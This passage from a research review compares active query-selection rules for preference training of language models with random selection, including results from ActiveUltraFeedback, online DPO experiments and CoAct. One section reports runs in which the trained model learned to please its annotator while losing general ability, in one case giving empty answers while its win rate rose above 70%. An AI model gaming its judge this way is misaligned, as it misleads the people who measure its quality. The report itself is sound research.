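Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report a larger saving with a different kind of rule. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected answers from 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each rule then chose one of the 435 possible pairs of answers per prompt. The rules that needed uncertainty estimates used an ensemble of small networks on frozen features. The annotator was a large language model, Qwen3 235B, which scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The answer with the higher average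 counted as the preferred one.

They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs, once as a reward model and once with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and averaged over four benchmarks for DPO.

| Rule | Pair it selects | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
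| InfoMax | The pair whose preference probability is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

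DRTS and DeltaUCB, the selection rules proposed by Melikidze and colleagues, led to better DPO results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. But they are designed to select pairs with large differences in quality, not pairs with informative labels. InfoMax, the rule closest to an information criterion, did worse than random selection for DPO. For reward modelling, it beat random selection by 0.019, just below the paper's 0.02 threshold for a significant difference.

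DeltaQwen had the best DPO result. It used no labels and instead assumed that the 32-billion-parameter model's answer was better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. A rule can therefore improve DPO without providing information about an annotator's preferences. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, so the quality of the answers matters as well as the label. InfoMax mostly selected answers from small, erratic models. Its preferred answers had an average score of 3.67, only slightly above the 3.56 average for losing answers under random selection.

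The advantage for reward modelling is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average improvements on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main experiment. The repeats may have used different settings, since the researchers tuned each rule separately for reward modelling and DPO. For DPO, both rules still achieved more than twice the improvement of random selection.

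### Fresh answers from the model in training

In online DPO, the answers come from the current version of the model being trained. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in this setting with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The experiments used 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The annotators were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

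They tested one heuristic, which first picks the prompts for which the model's answers have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by DPO. It uses neither Fisher information nor a Bayesian posterior, and its second step is close to the maximum-difference rule. The results are therefore evidence against this heuristic, but only weak evidence against Bayesian experimental design.

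Oh and colleagues compared the heuristic with random selection in 27 combinations of dataset, model and annotator, using the same number of labels for both. Their main measure was the win rate, which is how often the annotator prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all six with GPT-5 annotators. Many differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but some were larger. For example, with Qwen3-1.7B as the model and GPT-5-mini as the annotator, the win rate on harmlessness was 85% for random selection and 66% for the heuristic.

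The heuristic also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This twentyfold difference would matter less if people gave the labels. Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries, and those five minutes probably cost more than three minutes on a graphics processor. The extra computation could save money overall if it reduced the number of labels needed, but it didn't do so here.

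Oh and colleagues did find a possible benefit in runs prone to collapse, where the model learned to please the annotator but lost its general abilities. In an extreme case, a model gave only empty answers after 500 training steps, while its win rate rose above 70%. The table lists every combination in which either method lost more than nine percentage points on standard benchmarks, averaged over three runs.

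| Dataset | Model | Annotator | Random | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | −9.6 | 0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | −9.4 | −9.5 |
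| Instructions | Gemma-2B | Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |

The heuristic prevented collapse in all three harmlessness cases but in only one of the four instruction-following cases. Another instruction-following case collapsed with the heuristic but not with random selection. The averages and their spread suggest that typically one run in three collapsed, so a few unlucky runs could explain much of the pattern.

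### Gains from selection and gains from other changes

Some of the largest reported savings come from methods that change more than the selection rule. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) used one such method, CoAct, to train models on maths and physics problems, with 300 new labels in each of four rounds. GPT-5 gave the labels and could see the correct answers, so the labels measured correctness rather than taste. CoAct requests labels on problems where the model's answers are inconsistent, and on some where the model may be consistently wrong. It also trains the model on pairs that the model labels itself, treating its most frequent answer as correct, and on new problems that the model writes.

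The table shows the final accuracy of Llama3-8B, in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Entropy | 36.6 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Preference uncertainty and entropy | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| CoAct, selected labels only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Full CoAct | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, CoAct beat random selection by 9 points, but only about 2 points came from its choice of labels. On all three datasets, the simpler rule that combined preference uncertainty with entropy chose better labels than CoAct and also beat random selection, which is some evidence that selection can help with only 1,200 labels. Xu and colleagues describe their uncertainty rule as favoring uncertain preferences, while Oh and colleagues' rule favors large reward gaps, although both groups credit their rules to the same 2024 paper.

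Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on simulated choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched a standard one that used 200,000. The standard method collects all its labels on answers from the starting model and then trains once. The new method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, adds a small constant to the training signal to prevent a collapse in performance, and uses an ensemble to choose informative pairs. The tenfold reduction in labels combines the effects of all these changes. A fairer test of selection is to compare the new method with the paper's other online method, which updates just as often but asks about two answers picked at random from 16. The paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

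### Why the results differ

ActiveUltraFeedback's best rules and Oh and colleagues' heuristic all favor large reward gaps, but only ActiveUltraFeedback's rules beat random selection. One likely reason is that its answers came from 30 very different models and varied more in quality than answers from a single model would, so the rules could find large gaps. Melikidze and colleagues' tests support this. DRTS did much worse when only the 15 largest models supplied answers, but it did nearly as well with the five largest and five smallest as with all 30.

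A fixed pool can also contain many near-duplicates, as Melo and colleagues' pool did, so a selection rule can save labels just by avoiding them. In online training, the model writes new answers at every step. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are then already varied and relevant to the model's current behaviour, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve.

The starting features matter too. Melikidze and colleagues took theirs from an existing reward model, so their ensemble could tell good answers from bad ones early on. The reported saving doesn't count the preference labels that trained that reward model. Melo and colleagues took theirs from general language models, and warn that BAL-PM may select nonsensical prompts if such prompts are scattered across the feature space. But better features don't guarantee that selecting queries by information alone will help. On Reddit,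 it failed to beat random selection even with the largest frozen model.

Selection should matter most when the budget is small compared with the pool and the model still has a lot to learn. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, the best and worst methods finished 9 points apart for Llama3-8B, which started at 24% accuracy, but only 1.3 points apart for Qwen3-4B, which started at 88%. Melikidze and colleagues found that random selection did well with two alternatives to DPO once the dataset was large. But selection doesn't always help when the budget is small, as Gleave and Irving found no gain with 4,096 labels.

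The ranking of the rules can reverse depending on how success is measured. DeltaQwen was the best rule in the table for DPO and the worst for reward modelling. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection for both, but in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) it reached high performance with far fewer queries than random pairs. That study used the labels to train only the reward model and kept the language model fixed. Comparing two strong answers can help a reward model find the best one, but it gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

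### The shortage of human labels

Simulated annotators can make selection look better than it would be with people. Asghari and colleagues' annotator uses a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and draws each choice from the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumes. ActiveUltraFeedback's annotator always picks the answer with the higher score. Human labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of such comparisons, according to Melo and colleagues. Simulation can't explain all the positive results, though, because Oh and colleagues also used artificial annotators and found no consistent gain.

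Few studies of language models have tested query selection with human labels, and their results conflict. Gleave and Irving found no gain over random selection, while Melo and colleagues found a large one on the same data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports that a selection rule designed to determine preferences led to better predictions of human choices than random selection did, but *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* found no such advantage for D-optimal design.

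All four studies used comparisons that people had already labelled. This makes experiments easy to repeat, but a selection rule can only choose pairs in the dataset. Gleave and Irving note that this may underestimate the benefit, because new pairs of answers could be more informative. Existing labels also don't show how long people would take to answer the selected queries. If those queries took 50% longer than random ones, using a third fewer labels would save no time.
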